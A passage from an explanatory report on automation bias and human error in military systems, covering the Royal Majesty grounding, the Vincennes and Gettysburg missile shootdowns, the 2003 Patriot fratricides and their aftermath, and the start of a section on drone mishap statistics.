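On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a buoy marking a wreck on radar and mistook it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, which he expected in about that position. His relief did not see the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. The relief officer did not change course when lookouts then reported lights that did not belong on the planned route and, later, discoloured water ahead. At about 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but the accident cost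 about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, deficient design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the last officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. His response to the lookouts is a clear case of automation bias, because he kept following the display despite evidence from outside the system. The earlier mistake with the buoy is more understandable, because a real object appeared close to where the buoy would have been if the false position were correct. A check that should have exposed the error therefore seemed to confirm that the ship was on course.

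## Mistaken missile launches by two Aegis cruisers

Two American cruisers with the Aegis combat system have fired missiles at aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed another. The Royal Majesty's officers had about 34 hours to notice that their display was wrong, but a warship's crew may have four minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, using screens and spoken reports that may be wrong.

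### From radar contact to missile launch

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can follow many objects at once. The computers keep a record of each object, called a track, with a number, position, course, speed, height and assumed identity. A data link shares the tracks with other ships and aircraft.

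Radar shows where an aircraft is but not whose it is. Sailors in the combat information centre, a windowless room full of consoles, try to identify the aircraft by studying its flight path and the airline timetable, listening for its radar, and calling it on the radio. They also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

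The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the Vincennes launch almost button by button. It went roughly like this:

1. The radar detected an aircraft and the computers opened a track.
2. Operators gave the track an identity.
3. The captain decided to fire and turned a key.
4. The officer coordinating air defence selected the missile at his console.
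5. The missile supervisor assigned a guidance radar to the target and pressed "firing authorize".
6. The computers launched two missiles, and guidance radar lit up the target for the final seconds of their flight.

Crews can also load rules that let Aegis fire at matching tracks without a further order, but neither cruiser fired that way. On the Vincennes, people carried out every step from identifying the aircraft to pressing the final button. The air-defence officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when his console was prompting him to select a weapon. The launch could not go ahead until he pressed the right button, but no step in the sequence tested whether the aircraft was hostile.

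### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United States was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors, and American captains had orders not to wait for the first shot. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence reports warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

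On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes entered Iranian waters while it and another American warship were fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and headed towards the ships.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The tapes did not match the testimony on the aircraft's height, speed or transponder code.

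| Time (GMT) | Recorded data | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The radar detects an aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. It transmits the civil code 6760. | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track from Iran. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet and climbing, still with only the civil code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. Another operator puts "F-14" on the large screen. |
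| 06:51 | About 29 miles away, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander in the Gulf that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in reply. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, about 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain holds fire. |
| About 06:53:45 | 15 miles away, above 11,000 feet and climbing | Soon afterwards, a petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
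| 06:54:05 | Less than 12 miles away, above 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key. |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles away, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves. Operators later remember the aircraft at 6,000 to 8,000 feet. |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

The airliner never descended before the missiles struck. It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line. The ship's report that afternoon nevertheless described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Fogarty found that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Some of the crew apparently misremembered that altitude as a reading from before the launch. This memory error cannot explain the whole mistake, because the captain had heard reports of a descent before he turned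 the key.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight, although the officer they believed they had told did not remember hearing this. The Sides had an easier task because it was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it. Even so, its example shows that a crew could read the aircraft correctly at the time.

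### How the airliner became an F-14

The misidentification began with a separate identification friend or foe (IFF) console. Its operator could select a track on the screen, but the console continued to receive replies from a fixed distance until he changed that setting by hand. The US Department of Defense report concludes that he selected the airliner when it was over Bandar Abbas and left the distance setting there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew towards the ship.

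Military aircraft were parked at the airport, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. One of those aircraft probably replied with the military code 1100, which intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a track, never assigned that code to the airliner.

Radio calls did not correct the mistake. The Vincennes sent its warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the airline pilots were probably too busy climbing and talking to controllers to listen to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The captain, Will Rogers, took the silence as a sign of hostility, although a busy airline crew would not have answered either.

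### Why the crew reported a descent

The way Aegis displayed height may be part of the explanation. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its height as it changed. Height appeared only as one number among others on smaller console displays. To see that an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one.

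Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused height with range, or called out ranges that listeners took for heights. This is plausible, because at the start of the last minute the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, and its range was falling while its height was rising. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and did not blame the display, but he recommended adding an option to show height on the large screens. Crowe wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending" as well.

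The airliner's track number had also changed. The Vincennes first called it 4474, while the Sides reported it as 4131. The computers identified the two tracks as the same aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. In the 1990s, analysts, notably Kristen Dotterway and Nancy Roberts of the Naval Postgraduate School, raised the possibility that somebody who remembered the old number had asked about 4474 and received an answer about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's reasoning does not rule this out, since the error would have been in a person's memory and not in the link.

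The tapes partly support the idea. At 06:52 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and the two senior officers beside him selected on their consoles, so nobody can show that the wrong track influenced the decision to fire.

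Fogarty gave more weight to expectation and stress. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist told him that the petty officer, once convinced he was watching an F-14, might have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The petty officer thought the air-defence officer was weak and took it on himself to keep the captain informed, calling out at every gap on a crowded voice circuit and shouting by the end.

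One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the cruiser turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and equipment off the desks. Rogers thought the gunboats were the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

The crew's expectations also had some basis. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. But more than 1,000 airline flights a week crossed the area, and the count excludes flights that nobody thought worth challenging.

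"Scenario fulfillment" is better as a description of the gap between the tapes and the testimony than as proof of its cause. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their account would have fitted almost any error that made the aircraft seem more threatening. The order of events does support it, because the reports of a descent came after the crew had decided the aircraft was an F-14.

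Rogers had organised his team in a way that removed a check. He had put an experienced officer beside him to manage the air picture, which left a less experienced one in the usual air-defence post. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the console in front of the experienced officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer instead passed on the spoken reports, explaining that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

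Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and so much else looked threatening. Rogers testified that the report was one piece of information among many. All three levels of review cleared him of blame. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle. The reviewers were American officers judging an American ship, and they worked without the flight recorders, which Iran did not supply.

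### Research on decision displays

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in response to the shootdown. Its psychologists and engineers studied how officers in a combat information centre judge an unknown aircraft. They found that officers often build a story to explain the evidence, so it is important to keep in view the facts that do not fit.

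The programme built a prototype display that drew each track's height and range as a line, so that operators could see when an aircraft was climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions behind each view. The researchers reported that, in simulator trials, experienced officers needed to ask for less clarification and more often took suitable defensive action in time. The programme also trained teams to volunteer information and leaders to give regular summaries.

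A display like this would probably have exposed the false descent. It would have helped less with the false IFF code, which would have appeared in the list as evidence for an F-14 unless somebody questioned its source.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to Texas Standard. It commanded air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December the carrier's aircraft made the group's first strikes on Houthi positions. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

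By 23:23 GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the cruiser's watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. But two were still approaching, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer that quotes the Navy's redacted report. An F/A-18F Super Hornet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's landing controllers. Another was five miles behind it at 5,000 feet.

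The Gettysburg's team mistook two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain ordered a launch at one in self-defence, and about 40 seconds later the cruiser fired at the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

The crew of the leading jet saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The pilot of the other jet used full power to get away, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

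#### Equipment that hid its faults

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours before it, the IFF failed and had to be reset five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several sailors described frequent problems, including old IFF replies that stayed on the screen and replies that the system did not match with shared radar tracks. Yet the team on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty at the time.

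Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the findings came out, explains that the ship's IFF automatically sends an encrypted query before any missile launch, and a friendly reply blocks the shot. If the equipment loses the reply, a friendly jet looks the same as a missile that cannot answer. Unless they know about the fault and can look for other evidence, crew members who trust the IFF will take the missing reply as a sign of a threat.

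Link 16, the data link that lets aircraft report their position and identity to the ships, also had problems. It went down at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00, Air Force Times reports, and investigators found that it had performed poorly on the Gettysburg for weeks. The operators tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The cruiser had also limited its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the launches. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

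#### A group that had rarely worked together

The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Shukla, citing the same investigation, reports that it did so on 23 percent of flying days over the first three months of the deployment. The cruiser's crew did not take part in planning the strike. They had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which ships and aircraft would hand targets to each other. When the carrier reassigned some of its strike jets to air defence that night, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

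The group used "command by negation", meaning that a subordinate acts on his own judgement unless a superior stops him. If the superior hesitates, the action goes ahead, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale, although here a person rather than a computer made the first decision.

At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the Gettysburg had called a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the staff officer who could have countermanded the cruiser, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. That delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, because the cruiser fired both missiles near the start of those five minutes. To protect the second crew, someone would have had to recognise the mistake and stop the cruiser within about 40 seconds. The delay was more dangerous for any aircraft still in the air, including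 the third jet that the Gettysburg had targeted.

#### The Navy's verdict

The investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Washington Times (2025) adds that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The captain left the ship in January 2025 after a standard two-year tour, and it is unclear from the redacted report whether the Navy removed him for cause.

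U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF or the data link. The Navy's first public account of the McCain collision had also emphasised the crew more than the equipment.

Officers who briefed reporters were more open about the equipment. One said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. That figure covers Aegis faults in general, so it is not the cost of repairing the one that misled the Gettysburg's crew.

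Shukla also blames the division of command. One officer on the carrier controlled the fighters and another on the cruiser controlled the missiles, so the people who knew where the jets were did not control the weapons. Shukla compares the case with one in 2003, when a Patriot battery destroyed a British jet.

### Why a human decision prevented neither launch

A person decided to fire in both cases, but the captains faced different problems. The Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude and transponder code, but its officers believed their colleagues instead, which was nearly the reverse of automation bias. In Fogarty's opinion, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. On the Gettysburg, the main display showed the jets as unknown, so studying it more closely would not have been enough. The captain needed a reason to doubt the display, and the sailors who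 knew about the IFF failures had not given him one.

Telling crews to trust their equipment less might therefore have saved the Super Hornet but not Flight 655, and telling them to trust it more would have had the opposite effect. A captain can correct a mistake only if he has another source of information and enough time to use it. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

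In both cases, other people had better information. An officer in the Vincennes's combat information centre suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain of the Sides saw no threat. The Truman's landing controllers were already talking to one of the jets. None of them had both the authority to stop the launch and a clear enough view of what the firing ship was about to do.

The Navy also judged the captains by different standards. In 1988 it judged Rogers by what his team had told him and found that he had acted reasonably. In 2025 it judged the Gettysburg captain's decision against "the totality of information available", which included faults that he could have learned about. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because the correct height was on a console close to him. The stricter test gives a captain more reason to check his equipment before a fight, but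 it is less realistic about what anyone can check during one.

Leaving the decision to the computers might not have been safer. On the Vincennes, a rule that automatically labelled aircraft as assumed enemies applied only to speeds above 1,150 knots, so the airliner would not have triggered it. But under a rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" within ten miles, the ship would have destroyed the airliner, because standing orders gave that label to every track from Iran. On the Gettysburg, an automatic launch would have depended on the same faulty identification that misled the crew. The IFF check before launch could have protected the jets whatever the captain believed, but only if the ship had received and recognised their replies.

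## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within 11 days, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had mistaken the jets for missiles, as the Gettysburg's crew later did with two friendly jets. On both cruisers a person had to order each launch, but Patriot can also fire without an order, and at least one of the batteries involved was set to do so.

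### How a battery classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew runs them. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles too.

The computer uses an object's flight path and any reply to an IFF query to classify each track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions). According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.

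Identification and firing have separate settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University, describe them roughly as follows:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object | Decides whose it is from its position, speed, IFF reply and radio emissions |
| Automatic identification | Decides whose it is from the same evidence | Monitors the result |
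| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks the threats | Orders each shot |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at any track that meets set criteria | Can stop the engagement |

Semi-automatic engagement is at level 5 of Sheridan's scale and automatic engagement at level 6.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

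The Army at first told Patriot units not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

### The Tornado

Two Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, which was still 22 March in Britain. The second had just begun its descent. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their IFF query got no reply, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the second Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing its pilot and navigator.

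The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The board found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

A reply to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the launch. The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely reason was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them.

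The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would presumably not have helped if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

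Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while *Lessons learned*, an Australian Army article published by The Cove, gives three minutes from the misclassification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The board's figure is the best supported because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

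The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat but not spotting false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors.

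### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Patriot's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, this incident came closest of the three to a weapon operating unsupervised, and the pilot may have prevented another shootdown by firing first. The later official summaries do not confirm that detail, but an Army briefing on the war's friendly-fire incidents recommended operating such systems manually.

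### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Some units therefore put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery mistakenly reported an incoming Iraqi missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary, the battalion command centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target, and the matching reports made the units more confident.

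According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode would do.

This was mode confusion, and the new safeguard had made it possible. "Ready" normally described a launcher's state, but under the improvised arrangement it also allowed the computer to fire.

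Central Command's description is consistent with this account. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news story on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as saying that the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that two missiles then launched. The quoted passage also says that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching that status, but it doesn't explain how.

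The cause of the false alarm is less certain. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile but did not explain how, given that a missile is so much faster. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no object. In his account, the interceptor, a new type with its own radar seeker, searched for a ballistic missile near the end of its own flight and found White's aircraft. This would explain the difference in speed, but Hawley gives no supporting data, and in 2007 he had himself described the jet as misclassified.

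If interference affected both batteries, the second report did not independently confirm the first. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the same problem when it checked one dead-reckoning estimate against another.

An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not stopping the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which would have left very little time to stop them. Central Command announced that nobody would be disciplined.

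### What the 18 percent figure means

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were fratricides. These figures exclude the F-16 incident because the battery never fired.

Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable error rate for Patriot, let alone for automated weapons in general. One fewer mistake would have made the rate 10 percent, and one more would have made it 25 percent.

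The figure also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, the two shootdowns would have made up about 2 percent of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights.

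The 18 percent figure is the share of launches that were mistakes, while the rate per flight measures the risk to a friendly pilot. A computer that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A crew told to trust the system because it is usually right may not realise this.

### Hawley's diagnosis

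In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews were supposed to stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigators' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

The team traced the shootdowns to what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions and users adopt them without enough thought about the effect on the people involved. As in Bainbridge's argument, Patriot's operators had to handle whatever the computer could not. The designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them or how to train for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes,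 but nobody tested that assumption.

The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the software. The system's apparent success in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience. Army investigators criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for people with such limited training. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

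Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The crew may have the authority to stop a launch, but they do not know enough to tell when they should. Switching to semi-automatic mode does not solve this. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator approved the engagement of a misidentified track.

Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, and in it warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that this version had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make, not when or how often they will make them.

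His description of the crews' mistake as automation bias fits the Tornado case less well, because the isolated crew had little evidence against what the computer showed them. They could have waited for the track to change, but the symbol, the flight path and the missing IFF reply all indicated a missile. Better training alone would not have produced the missing IFF reply. The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance of encrypted IFF first among the shortcomings it found, ahead of the lack of a shared air picture and Patriot's largely automatic operation.

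### What the Army changed

The two main recommendations from Hawley's team were that the Army redesign the operators' role so that people made the firing decisions, and that it develop much greater expertise in its crews. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that comes from conscious problem-solving and not from simply accepting the computer's recommendation.

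The Army went furthest in changing the equipment. It replaced the improvised use of standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, Patriot cannot fire until an operator explicitly agrees, so a launcher can be ready without the computer having permission to fire. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* also lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software to identify aircraft better.

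In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command team, modelled partly on a warship's combat information centre. Hawley, whose colleagues helped evaluate the test, reports that simulated fratricides were still far too common. The soldiers had not been properly trained, so evaluators could not separate faults in the new system from lack of skill. The test did suggest that the Army had not yet solved the training problem.

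Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school then tried a different kind of training, in which expert instructors led crews through repeated practice. The trial went well, and units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important, and kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they became experts.

Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight of firing decisions, and crews practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. However, training was not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes when a test departed from its script. Most of this account comes from Hawley, whose advice the Army had only partly followed, but the Pentagon's director of operational testing also found that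 operating Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

More human control can also delay the response to a real attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in that war. He supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

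### Comparing the Army and the Navy

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can automate much the same tasks, so Kahn and colleagues used them to compare how the two services manage similar technology. They describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned sailors that their IFF might be faulty.

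The comparison seems to favour the Navy on automation bias, but the researchers do not rank the two services. They call neither approach fail-safe and cite the Vincennes as a case in which people misread a system that was working correctly. Their evidence is mainly policies, training documents and a few accidents, and does not include how often either service's crews accepted or caught a computer's mistake.

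A month after the report came out, the Gettysburg fired on two Super Hornets. Its crew had much of what the Navy's approach is supposed to provide, including a full watch team and a captain who made the decision himself, but the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly.

The 1991 manual advised sailors who got no correct IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A sailor could therefore know that IFF was unreliable and still treat a missing reply as a sign of a threat. The manual was more than 30 years old by then, and there is no evidence that the Gettysburg's crew were following it.

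The shootdown shows that requiring people to identify aircraft is a weak safeguard when they depend on the same faulty equipment as the computer. One case does not prove that the Navy's approach is no better than the Army's.

### Two shootdowns in 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected safely.

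Many commentators assumed that a Patriot was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons, although it also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Investigators had not yet explained the incident, but if a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the losses do not belong in Patriot's record.

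The United States lost an F-16 on 4 December 2026. The American command's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft targeted it by mistake, which would rule out a ground-based battery. Central Command took more than a year to publish its conclusions on each of the 2003 shootdowns, and its summary on the F/A-18 still did not explain why the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

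## Mishap statistics and surveys of drone crews

Researchers have counted accidents and surveyed crews about their work to learn how often drones crash and how often the crews are at fault. Most of the figures come from the American armed forces.

### How the armed forces count mishaps

The American military calls an accident a "mishap" and classifies it by the cost of the damage or by the worst injury. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) gives the limits for each class. They rose in fiscal 2010, which began in October 2009.

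| Class | Damage before fiscal 2010 | Damage from fiscal 2010 | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million or more | $2 million or more | A death or permanent total disability |
| B | $200,000 to $1 million | $500,000 to $2 million | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital |
| C | $20,000 to $200,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | An injury that costs at least a day's work |

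The limit for Class A has since risen to $2.5 million. A mishap that destroys an aircraft is also Class A, although Pentagon rules exempt smaller drones. Raising the limit lowers the number of Class A mishaps without preventing any crashes. When Taranto applied the old limits to drone mishaps from 2010 and 2011, five moved up from Class B to Class A.

To compare fleets of different sizes, safety officers calculate the number of mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. A new drone that flies 2,000 hours in its first year and crashes once has a rate of 50. The rate would have been zero with no crashes and 100 with two. Statistically, one crash in 2,000 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 280. A fleet with ten crashes in 200,000 hours has a rate of 5, and the plausible range narrows to between 2 and 9.

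The Predator flew fewer than 3,000 hours in 1997, so a single crash would have added more than 33 to its mishap rate per 100,000 flight hours. In 2006 it flew almost 60,000 hours, and each crash added less than 2.

### Whether drones crash 50 times as often

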